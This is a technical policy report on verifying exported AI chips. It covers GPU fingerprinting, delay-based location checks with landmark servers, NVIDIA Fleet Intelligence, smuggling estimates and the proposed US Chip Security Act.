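The maps also do badly on the fourth requirement. Alpay and Başaran found that a simple formula, with one term for the multiprocessor, one for the memory location and one for the interaction between them, accounts for 98% of the variation in a map. An operator could therefore reproduce most of a map of more than 36,000 entries from about 800 stored numbers, or just record the whole map. Alpay and Alpay argue that a stand-in GPU can't reproduce the enrolled GPU's map. That holds if the stand-in returns its own measurements, but an operator who controls the software can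 make it return the enrolled GPU's recorded map.

Timing is more convincing as a way to check a GPU's model. In Alpay and Alpay's measurements, the multiprocessors of an H200 split into two groups of 66, and those of a B200 into two groups of 74, while an older V100 showed no split. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar check based on small differences in how different types of GPU round numbers. These tests could catch a cloud company that bills for a B200 and supplies something cheaper, but they can't distinguish one B200 from another.

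### One chip among 100,000

A verifier can confirm a chip's claimed identity, such as GPU 137, with one comparison. Finding an unknown chip in a register of *N* chips takes *N* comparisons, and each adds another chance of a false match.

Tee and Happel's 24 GPUs form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. Suppose none of the pairs ever produced a false match, and treat the pairs as independent. If the true probability of a false match is *p* for each pair, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁷⁶. This falls to 5% when

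*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/276) ≈ 1.1%.

Even with no false matches among the 24 GPUs, the false-match rate could be as high as 1.1% per pair, at 95% confidence. At that rate, each chip in a register of 100,000 could match about 1,000 others. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of 24 GPUs is too small to show that. The 1.1% limit assumes that the pairs are independent, which is optimistic because each GPU appears in 23 of them. With only 12 pairs that have no GPU in common, the upper limit is 22%.

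Using several challenges would reduce false matches, as Tee and Happel suggest. The table uses the 1.1% limit and assumes that a false match on one challenge doesn't make a false match on another more likely.

| Chips in the register | One challenge | Two challenges | Three challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 108 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1,080 | 12 | 0.13 |

That assumption needs testing too. If two chips look alike because the factory disabled the same multiprocessors in both, they may look alike on every challenge.

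To keep the chance of any false match in a register of 100,000 chips below about 1%, *p* must be at most one in ten million. Showing this with a single challenge would take about 30 million pairs of GPUs without a false match, which 7,700 GPUs provide. A manufacturer or a large cloud company could run that test, but a small research team would struggle to.

Results from larger groups suggest some caution. Hohentanner and colleagues identified the right device 70% of the time among 500. Laor and colleagues stored ten sets of measurements for each of roughly 2,000 volunteers' devices and identified the right one only 9% of the time, compared with 0.05% for guessing. Both methods ran inside a web browser, which makes precise measurement harder, so a program with full access to an H200 should do better.

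Confirming one identity is easier, but it requires a rule for rejecting chips. Tee and Happel match each GPU to the closest fingerprint in the register, so even an unregistered GPU gets a match. A verifier would have to set a maximum distance for a match, and Tee and Happel don't report error rates for such a limit. If the limit is too strict, genuine chips will be rejected. The interval for two runs allows an error rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, checking all 512 GPUs in the example cluster daily could produce almost eight false alarms a day.

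### Age, heat and new drivers

A GPU may stay in service for five years, and none of these experiments lasted nearly that long. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) lists temperature, supply voltage and silicon ageing as factors that change the responses of PUFs in general. The GPU studies have tested some of these factors.

| Change | Evidence |
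|---|---|
| Restart | Laor and colleagues' accuracy on ten Intel machines was up to 93% in ordinary tests and 50.3% after a restart |
| Software update | Their accuracy fell from about 90% to 60% when the browser went from version 80 to 81 |
| Heavy load | Alpay and Başaran trained a model on an idle L40 to recognise individual multiprocessors; under load it was right 8.5% of the time, or 91.4% after retraining |
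| Temperature | Laor and colleagues saw no effect between 26.4 and 37 °C and didn't test outside that range |
| Passing time | Over 24 days, their accuracy in one browser fell slightly |

Hohentanner and colleagues report more encouraging results. They collected over two million fingerprints and found that accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions. Their counter race is the basis of Tee and Happel's program, so the result may carry over to the H200. Tee and Happel haven't yet tested whether their fingerprints survive a restart, a change of temperature or a journey by lorry. Surviving the journey matters a great deal for exported chips, because the manufacturer would take the fingerprint before shipping them.

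The verifier could register each chip again after a driver update, but only if it knows that the chip is the same one. Otherwise, an owner could swap the GPU just before the new registration, and the verifier would accept the replacement as the original. A valid signature from the device identity key would show that the chip is the same, but then the fingerprint depends on the key it was supposed to replace.

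### Registering enough challenges

A verifier should use each challenge only once, because the owner can record the response. Registering one challenge takes eight runs of 2.9 seconds each, or about 23 seconds of GPU time.

| Checks over five years | Challenges per GPU | Time to register one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 260 | 1.7 hours |
| Daily | 1,825 | 11.8 hours |
| Every 15 minutes, as with the leases on data keys | 175,200 | 47 days |

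Weekly checks look feasible. Registering 100,000 GPUs would take about 168,000 GPU-hours, which a factory could add to its normal testing. Checking every 15 minutes is impractical unless registration becomes much faster.

The seeds should also differ from chip to chip. Tee and Happel register all their GPUs with the same seeds, which lets them search for the closest match. But an owner of two GPUs could see a seed in the challenge to one, run it on the other, and save the answer for a later challenge. With separate seeds, the verifier can still confirm that a GPU is a particular registered chip, but it can no longer search the register for an unknown one. It could reserve a few shared seeds for inspections, when an official has the chip in hand and nobody has time to prepare an answer.

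The stored responses need as much protection as a manufacturer's signing keys. Someone who steals them can answer every remaining challenge without owning any of the chips.

### Imitating a chip

The owner of a GPU can run the fingerprinting program as often as they like. At 2.9 seconds a run, a GPU produces almost 30,000 responses a day, all of which can be used to train a model to predict the next one. *Physical Layer Security* (2020) describes a PUF as hiding a random function, so predicting its responses is an ordinary machine-learning problem. A designer can build a PUF to resist this attack, but NVIDIA didn't design the H200 as a PUF, and nobody knows how hard its races are to predict.

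Tee and Happel acknowledge that they haven't established this. They developed their program by trial and error, without detailed knowledge of how the chip works inside, and they call for repeated attempts to break it. If the verifier also times the reply, an imitation would have to be fast as well as accurate.

Their fallback is to develop many different fingerprinting programs. An owner who had learned to imitate all the known ones could still face an unknown one in the next challenge. This would be a useful deterrent, but the verifier can check a response only if it has already run that program on that chip. Every secret program would therefore have to exist before the chips leave the factory, or inspectors would have to visit the chips to register new ones.

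### With a key, or instead of one

*CPU-Auth* (2026) calls hardware fingerprints inherently less secure than a dedicated security component, but much cheaper and easier to deploy widely. That is a fair description for current GPUs. The H200 already has a fused key, so a fingerprint is worth adding only if someone might extract that key.

A fingerprint would add little in the example cluster, where the owner controls the building and can already detect an unregistered GPU by its key. It could help more with exported chips, where the owner may be the attacker. If the verifier requires both a signature and a fingerprint, a thief with a stolen key must also keep the chip available or build a good imitation of it. Because genuine chips will sometimes fail the fingerprint test, a mismatch should lead to a second test and then an inspection rather than an automatic ban.

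A customer renting GPUs without attestation could use a fingerprint in place of a key to notice that the provider has moved a job to a different machine. The customer still shouldn't send sensitive data to those GPUs, because a fingerprint contains no information about the firmware or about who can read the memory. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this limit and consider the manufacturer's attestation stronger wherever it's available.

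Before a chip's physical behaviour could replace the key on an exported chip, the method would have to be tested on thousands of GPUs of each model, over several years and many driver versions. People who know the chip's design would also have to make serious attempts to imitate its behaviour. Tee and Happel's result is a good reason to start those tests.

Manufacturers could also use a weak PUF to protect the key. The chip would derive its key from its own irregularities each time it starts, so there would be no stored copy to extract while the power is off. Van Aubel and colleagues favoured a design of this kind, in which the PUF's data never leaves the processor. The verifier would still receive an ordinary signature, and each of the 100,000 chips would have its own key, so the verifier wouldn't need to search for the closest match. But the manufacturer has to build this into the chip,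 so it can't help with GPUs already in use.

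## Measuring where a chip is

A valid signature or matching fingerprint can show that a particular GPU answered a challenge, but not where the GPU is. The answer would be the same from Kuala Lumpur as from Shenzhen, even though an exported chip's location determines whether someone has broken the law. A verifier therefore needs a measurement of location that the chip's holder can't easily falsify. The most promising is the time the chip takes to reply.

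### Satellites and internet addresses

GPS can locate a receiver to within about 3 to 100 metres, but it works badly for servers. The signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), so the receiver needs an outside antenna, which the data centre's operator controls. Faking the signals also costs only about $200, according to Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

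Signals from some newer satellite services are harder to fake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) names two such services, the authenticated signal of Europe's Galileo system and Satellite Time and Location. Authentication shows that a signal came from the satellite, but not that the antenna receiving it is near the GPU. An operator could leave the antenna on the approved building and forward its signal to a chip in another country.

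A chip's internet (IP) address is even weaker evidence of its location. Companies sell databases that match addresses to places, but nobody has a complete record of the true locations. *Where are you?*, a post by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes some of the early mapping as little more than guesswork, later supplemented with maps that internet providers published of their own networks. An operator can also send traffic through a proxy or a virtual private network, so that it appears to come from a different address. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of location evidence easy to spoof.

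### A limit set by the speed of light

In a delay-based location check, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Suppose the challenge travels along a path of length *a*, the reply returns along a path of length *b*, and both move at speed *v*. Routers and the chip itself add a further delay *p*. The round-trip time is then

*T* = (*a* + *b*)/*v* + *p*.

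Neither path can be shorter than the straight-line distance *d* between landmark and chip, and *p* can't be negative. So *T* is at least 2*d*/*v*, which gives

*d* ≤ ½ *vT*.

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. A reply after 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip within 79 km of the landmark, and one after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. The landmark times the exchange using only its own clock, so tampering with the host's clock doesn't help the operator.

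Timing a reply to one landmark places the chip within a disk on the map, and timing replies to several places it where their disks overlap. Suppose two landmarks are 1,800 km apart and each gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of both. Treating the ground as flat, the overlap is 200 km wide and about 870 km long. It covers roughly 117,000 square kilometres, less than 4% of either disk. A third landmark off to one side would shorten the overlap.

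Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, about 1.5 times as fast as signals in fibre, so an operator with a chain of radio masts could respond from outside a radius calculated from the speed in fibre. A verifier who worries about this should multiply every radius by 1.5. The 79 km radius then becomes about 118 km, which is still useful.

For ordinary traffic, the formula instead overestimates distance. Cables follow roads and coastlines, and routers hold packets in queues, so a reply after 10 milliseconds usually comes from much nearer than 1,000 km. An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes correcting for this by calibration. Landmarks at known positions ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance in that region. Following earlier academic work, a curve drawn above about 95% of these measurements then gives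 the maximum distance for each delay.

Calibration makes the disks smaller, but they no longer certainly contain the chip. About 5% of the measurements lie above the curve, so for roughly one landmark in 20, the true location can be outside the disk. With ten landmarks whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one disk wrongly excludes an honest chip is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The software that combines the disks therefore has to work even when a few are inconsistent with the rest. The method the note favours does this, which also helps if an attacker has taken over some landmarks.

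Calibration also makes it easier for a well-equipped opponent to cheat. IAPS warns about dark fibre, cables that a company leases for its own use, where traffic avoids the usual queues and detours. If the calibrated curve converts 10 milliseconds to 500 km, a chip on a straight private cable could be almost 1,000 km away and still pass. Dark fibre can't defeat the uncalibrated limit, so a verifier should use that limit when it expects a well-funded opponent.

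### Why a slow reply proves little

An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because the operator of a chip in the next street could wait 50 milliseconds before answering.

Before anyone applied delay-based location methods to AI chips, *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) noted that common versions worked in real time but were vulnerable to manipulated delays. It proposed a network of verifiers to check where websites' servers were.

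AI Frontiers argues that added delay would be noticeable because it would make the region of possible locations suspiciously wide, perhaps the whole globe. A wide region is a reason to investigate a chip but only weak evidence of smuggling, since an overloaded router or a badly placed landmark has the same effect. The design note recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. If 1% of chips that haven't been smuggled fail on a given day, a register of 100,000 such chips produces 1,000 false alarms daily. Requiring failures on three days in a row would cut this to one every ten days if the failures were independent, but they often won't be, because a bad network route can last for weeks.

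The better rule is to require proof that a chip is somewhere it is allowed to be, and never to infer from a delay that it is somewhere forbidden. The difficulty of proving this depends on geography. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, so a reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 19 milliseconds rules out mainland China. Allowing for radio links lowers the threshold to about 12.5 milliseconds. An ordinary connection within Malaysia should easily be fast enough. The Taiwan Strait, however, is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A landmark on the Taiwanese shore there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds, and the round trip to a data centre 100 km down the coast takes at least 1 millisecond because of distance alone. The design note therefore calls for extra landmarks between Taiwan and China and near the border between the two Koreas.

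### Whose reply it is

Response time by itself locates only the device that answered. A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply to pings while the GPUs run in Shenzhen. The reply therefore has to depend on a fresh nonce and a secret that only the right chip holds.

With such a reply, the relay attack that defeats ordinary attestation mostly stops working. The computer in Kuala Lumpur can still forward the nonce to the GPU in Shenzhen and pass back the valid answer, but the cities are about 2,500 km apart, so the relay adds at least 25 milliseconds over fibre. If someone has extracted the key from the chip, however, the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the reply itself and avoid this delay. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding a secure processor to AI hardware, predicts that stronger physical protection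 of the key will make location checks much more trustworthy, even though the checks need no other new capability.

Signing takes time too, and the landmark measures only the total delay, including both signing and travel. If producing a signed report takes 20 milliseconds, the limit grows by 2,000 km. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but then an operator who found a way to sign faster could place the chip farther away than the calculated limit.

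A practical check avoids this by completing the slow steps before the timed one. The GPU and the confidential virtual machine on its host attest as usual, and the virtual machine and the landmark agree on a shared secret *K*. The landmark then sends a nonce *n* and times how long the virtual machine takes to return H(*K* ‖ *n*). Computing one hash takes a few microseconds, and a delay of ten microseconds adds only 1 km to the distance estimate. The landmark repeats this, typically 20 times in the design note, and keeps the shortest time because congestion can only add delay.

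These quick replies locate the host processor rather than the GPU. GPUs generally can't run the exchange themselves, so the host does it for them, and the verifier still needs evidence that the GPU is in the same server. The design note calls for the host to do no more than pass on messages the GPU has signed, which would locate the GPU itself but add the signing time back into the measurement. It predicts that newer chips that combine the two processors will ease the problem.

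### Experiments on real machines

A 2024 report by Brass and Aarne applied the method to AI chips. They concluded that software alone could locate existing chips with a precision between 10 and 1,000 km, but that moderately and highly capable adversaries could still manipulate the method.

A small team has since made a working version for NVIDIA's H100. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) reports that a few generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. The landmarks were ordinary servers rented from Google Cloud Run, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. So the method needs no new hardware. Neither account gives an error rate for the demonstration or describes an attempt to cheat it.

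For rented landmarks, the design note advises against data centres that carry traffic over a private backbone, as large cloud companies do, because the backbone can add delay. It recommends sites connected directly to the chip users' internet providers.

Alpay and Alpay made the most detailed measurements on rented AI hardware, testing location as well as mapping memory delay. For each machine, they checked whether the claimed site and a set of decoy cities lay inside all the disks.

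| Machine | Landmarks used | Smallest disk (radius) | Placed within | Decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine, claimed to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Continental scale only | 9 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 270 km of its claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | 44 km of its claimed site | 11 of 11 |

The Sofia test used ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command. Routers give these messages low priority, and 18 of the 48 landmarks produced no measurement. The smallest disk was so large that it included Reykjavik, and Alpay and Alpay had to use the network's Bulgarian registration to determine where the machine was. (They count 11 decoys in this test but list only ten.) The rented machine also appears to have sent the pings itself. If so, a dishonest operator could have shortened the recorded times, which would remove the only guarantee the method offers.

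For the B200, they measured in the other direction, from 169 probes around the world to the machine. It didn't answer ordinary pings, so the probes connected to an open port on it. The probes belong to RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network whose results anyone can look up. The nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km disk, and combining the probes' measurements put the machine within 44 km of the claimed data centre. The V100's result is looser mainly because its nearest reliable probe was farther away.

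One of the 169 probes reported a reply in under a millisecond, but its registered location was too far away for that. Alpay and Alpay discarded the probe as wrongly registered because the other 168 agreed with one another. With four landmarks instead of 169, one wrong location would have been much harder to spot. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn that an adversary who controls a landmark can falsify the travel times without touching the network.

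These are good results for coarse location, but the probes timed a network port, and the GPU did not have to do anything during the 0.79 milliseconds. Alpay and Alpay rely on the memory map to link the location to the GPU, but the two measurements happen separately, and a hash only shows that someone recorded them together. An operator could put the port in one country and run the memory test in another. The decoys, such as Sydney, were also easy to reject, whereas an export official needs to reject a site just across a border.

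The Foundation for American Innovation cites a median error of about 60 miles and concludes that country-level accuracy would be nearly perfect, but a median doesn't show how large the errors are in the worse half of the results. According to the design note, researchers achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 nodes, while others needed 450 landmarks for similar precision in the United States. Accuracy will probably be worse in regions with fewer network connections, and some popular smuggling routes run through those regions.

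### Fingerprints take too long

Tee and Happel want their fingerprint to replace the key in the timed exchange. The landmark would send a seed and check both the returned fingerprint and how long it took to arrive.

The trouble is that their program runs for about 2.9 seconds, and the verifier has to subtract this from the total before calculating a distance. Any uncertainty about the running time becomes uncertainty about the distance. Tee and Happel don't say how much the time varies, but suppose it varies by 1%. That is 29 milliseconds, and

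½ × 200,000 km/s × 0.029 s = 2,900 km,

which is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. To keep the uncertainty to 100 km, the verifier would have to know the running time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03%.

Even a program with a perfectly steady running time would leave the chip's location uncertain. Tee and Happel point out that an owner might optimise the code or overclock the chip, and a 1% gain in speed would hide the same 2,900 km of distance.

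Separating the two tests doesn't help much. If the landmark timed only a quick reply made with the key and asked for the fingerprint afterwards, without a tight deadline, a thief with the extracted key could answer the quick challenge in Kuala Lumpur and have the real GPU in Shenzhen produce the fingerprint. The fingerprint therefore has to be part of the timed exchange, which means the program that produces it has to be short. A program that took 10 milliseconds and varied by 1% would add only 10 km to the uncertainty in the chip's distance. But it would also run about 290 times fewer races between threads, and Tee and Happel haven't shown that so short a run can recognise a chip.

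### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's own product in this area is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners, operators and tenants of its data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each node to send data to a dashboard that NVIDIA hosts. The agent's source code is public, and NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning it can't change the host's settings.

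Most of what NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service reports concerns maintenance, including power, temperature, utilisation, memory errors, and the condition of NVLink and the network. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that customers can get alerts when a value crosses a threshold and download an inventory of their machines as a spreadsheet. The service also attests GPUs daily or on demand, using the same online verifier and reference values as confidential computing. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper, a generation of chips that smugglers have traded heavily. The limit is in the service, since NVIDIA's verifier can handle the H100, which is a Hopper chip.

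NVIDIA says little about location in its descriptions of the service. The dashboard groups nodes into "compute zones", which NVIDIA defines as nodes enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. The zone therefore seems to be a label assigned at enrolment, not a measurement. The account of a delay-based feature comes from the press. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an NVIDIA official said the software would use the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers to locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can. Avellar and Grunewald say the feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell.

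Fleet Intelligence could help an honest company notice that a rack has disappeared from its inventory. It offers little against a smuggler, who won't install the agent. NVIDIA stresses that the service is optional and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or "kill switch". This reassures foreign customers, but it means that a chip without the agent sends no reports. The service could work as an export check only if someone other than the chips' holder knew which chips should be reporting.

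### Costs and rival methods

The most recent broad comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026. They judged methods by whether a verifier can trust the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists attack and how easily it can be repeated. They rated physical inspections and a central system of delay-based checks as the most feasible, and they recommend using the inspections to follow up leads from the checks. Other ways of finding a chip's position did worse, as did inventory software, video inspections and mailing chips in for inspection.

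CSET expects the delay-based system to be cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows, and calls its cost "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald give figures from Brass and Aarne of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Spread over 100,000 chips, the landmarks would cost $25 to $125 per chip per year. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or $36,000 to $50,000 each, so the landmarks would cost well under 1% of a chip's price each year. These figures exclude the cost of investigating alarms, which is probably larger.

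| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | Landmarks time signed replies | Blind until the chip is online | High |
| On-site inspection | Officials or auditors visit and compare serial numbers | Labour and travel; staged equipment | High |
| Random return request | The owner ships a named chip to an embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours | Needs staff who can recognise a fake | High |
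| Video inspection or walkthrough | Staff or fixed cameras show the racks live | Synthetic video | Medium |
| Export documents | Auditors trace sales and shipping records | Forgery and shell companies | Low |

The two studies disagree about returned chips, which CSET ranks below delay-based checks. Returns have one clear strength, which is that a few requests reveal a lot. If a buyer has diverted 10% of its chips, 20 random requests will hit at least one of them with a probability of

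1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Avellar and Grunewald also think the burden would be small, because data centres replace failed GPUs anyway. In one group of 1,056 GPUs, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. But each request takes a working GPU out of service for days, so nobody could repeat the request weekly across 100,000 chips.

Inspections have missed fake hardware that attestation could have caught. US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China and set out non-working replicas for the inspectors, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then getting a cryptographic attestation from a chip that is switched on, which a replica couldn't provide because it has no key to sign with.

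CSET researchers support location checks but think their shortcomings have received too little attention. The most serious may be that the checks don't work before a chip is installed. A GPU in a crate can't respond to a landmark, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, through shell companies that relabel the goods and then disappear. A chip diverted in transit never reports a location, so the system can only detect that it didn't come online when expected. Some chips that don't come online will be spares in storage, and telling them apart from smuggled ones takes an investigator and a good record of who bought which chips.

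### Chips that are offline

Some legitimate clusters, especially those with the most sensitive data, are "air-gapped", meaning they have no outside connection. Others are connected through a firewall that blocks unexpected messages. The firewall needs only a narrow exception, limited to the landmarks' addresses and to short messages of fixed length. Air-gapped clusters need another approach. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says the proposed US law would accept on-site audits or a certification from an American company that keeps control of the chips.

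Timing can still help on such a site if the landmark is inside. The 2025 proposal for hardware-enabled guarantees notes that a landmark very close to the chip can give a very precise measurement, and that the landmark may be a secure device of the same kind. An inspector could bring a sealed landmark, connect it to the cluster's internal network and challenge all 512 GPUs in an afternoon. Replies within 0.5 milliseconds would put every machine within 50 km of the landmark, and no distant machine could be answering because the network has no outside connection. The inspector would leave with only a signed list of identities and times.

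Someone has to make sure that the landmark stays in place. If thieves move it along with the cluster, its measurements will still look correct.

The same proposal describes a more private version for connected chips. The secure device contacts the landmarks, possibly anonymously, and works out its own position. It then signs only a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area". The owner reveals less, but because the chip now does the timing, the verifier has to trust the device's clock and firmware as well as its key.

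### Location as a condition for data keys

A data owner can add location to the conditions for releasing a data key. In the example cluster, the owner would put a small landmark server in the locked room. The people who run the key server, not the cluster's operator, would control it. The new row in the policy would require a measurement from the last minute in which at least one of 20 timed replies arrived within 0.5 milliseconds.

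The timed reply must come from the same virtual machine that will receive the data keys. Otherwise, one machine could pass the location test and another could collect the keys. The virtual machine already has a key pair for its request, *pk* and *sk*. If the landmark encrypts the secret *K* to *pk*, only the holder of *sk* can answer in time. The key server then sends the data keys to the same *pk*.

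Suppose thieves drive node 17 to a city 300 km away. Its hardware keys are intact, so it still passes attestation. But unplugging it erased the data keys from its memory, so it has to request them again. Its reply now takes at least 3 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight fibre, so the key server refuses the request. Leaving a relay in the old rack doesn't help, because the relay also has to wait for node 17's reply.

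A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since a network fault can also cause one, but this does little harm here. If a key server withholds the key after every slow reply, a fault only delays a job until staff fix the network, whereas an export official who treated every slow reply as a crime would accuse innocent companies. The owner should first measure normal reply times for a few weeks and then set the threshold a little above them.

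A threshold of 0.5 milliseconds still allows a chip to be 50 km from the landmark, or 75 km over radio, so a chip moved to a workshop across town would pass. The owner has to rely on the guards, seals and entry logs to protect against theft over short distances. The location check is more useful when the data must stay in one country and the owner can't visit the building, as with a hospital that rents machines abroad. A few landmarks inside the country, well away from its borders, could then replace the one in the locked room.

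Engineers from JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Oracle and other companies are drafting a standard format for this kind of condition. In the scheme by Krishnan and colleagues, software on the host collects location data from sensors, and the TPM signs it in the same quote as the machine's start-up measurements. This prevents a machine's operator from combining its software state with another machine's location. But the location can still be false, because the TPM will also sign a faked GPS position. A later IETF draft can add a signed statement from a mobile network operator, and a program gets its credentials only after all the evidence passes verification. The network operator's statement is better evidence because it comes from outside the building, and a landmark's timing record could serve the same purpose.

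## Laws that would require exported chips to be located

Whether an AI chip export is legal depends largely on where the chip ends up, which its manufacturer often doesn't know. NVIDIA's chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies before anyone uses them. Smugglers usually route chips through a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia, as Transformer reports, so the seller's records show a lawful customer there.

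The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few people to trace smuggled chips. Location checks and inspections could help, but smugglers won't agree to them voluntarily. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of checking a condition of export.

### How many chips have reached China

The most detailed public estimate of smuggled computing power comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its central figure is the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

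Epoch AI based this number on two estimates. The first, based on exports, added up publicly alleged smuggling cases and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The estimates are fairly close, but this is unsurprising because both have very wide ranges.

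Much of the uncertainty in estimates of chip smuggling comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that are caught. Epoch AI considered rates from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 80%, every 100 chips detected imply 125 smuggled, and at 10% they imply 1,000.

The export-side figure also depends heavily on two cases. Publicly alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed account for 252,000, or 89%. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA could find about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went,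 and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. The best-established cases are much smaller, and the plea deal in one of them, Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He still did not believe that the company Megaspeed had diverted chips, though NVIDIA had stopped selling to it in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look at some of the boxes.

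In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he believes NVIDIA never supplied a buyer that it thought was passing restricted chips to China or planned to. This claim covers only what NVIDIA thought, so it can be true even if hundreds of thousands of chips have gone there. It also means that a seller has a legal reason not to look too closely unless the law requires it to.

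### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill has changed several times. The details here come from the version that its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Negotiators may have changed some of it since.

The requirement covers advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, that makers design or market for data centres. Gaming cards, ordinary host processors and network switch chips are exempt. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, but not to chips in the United States. A smuggler who buys chips from an American dealer and ships them abroad without a licence would therefore start with hardware that the requirement had not yet covered. The requirement also wouldn't cover chips already in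 China.

Each exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that lets officials reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others the Secretary of Commerce adds. Four kinds of mechanism qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
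- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that the Secretary considers reliable;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that the chip has not been diverted.

The statements, which the bill calls "attestations", are promises by a company, not signed reports from hardware. An American company can use them only if it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large US cloud company with data centres abroad could comply this way without installing anything.

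Under the bill's June 2026 wording, an exporter could comply through audits alone if the Commerce Department agreed. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, such as landmark servers for new distributors in Malaysia and annual statements for an established cloud company in Germany. Supporters often describe the bill as a location requirement. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar smuggling case shows urgent need for bipartisan Chip Security Act*, committee chair John Moolenaar said it would "require location verification". An August 2025 version from the US House of Representatives (2025) did require a mechanism that permits location verification.

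The reporting duty has become weaker. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. It required a rule for reporting every case in which a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The duty covered evidence of tampering, such as an attempt to fake a location. In June the wording changed from a rule that "includes" this duty to one that "may include" it. If the Commerce Department left the duty out, a company whose 500 chips stopped responding would have no specific duty under this law to report it.

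The bill doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence that disables a chip outside an approved area, or anything else that could limit what the chip can do. It also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. These clauses don't prohibit such features, and a neighbouring clause preserves the department's other export powers. Still, a smuggled chip would keep working normally, and the law would affect only the people who sell, buy and move it.

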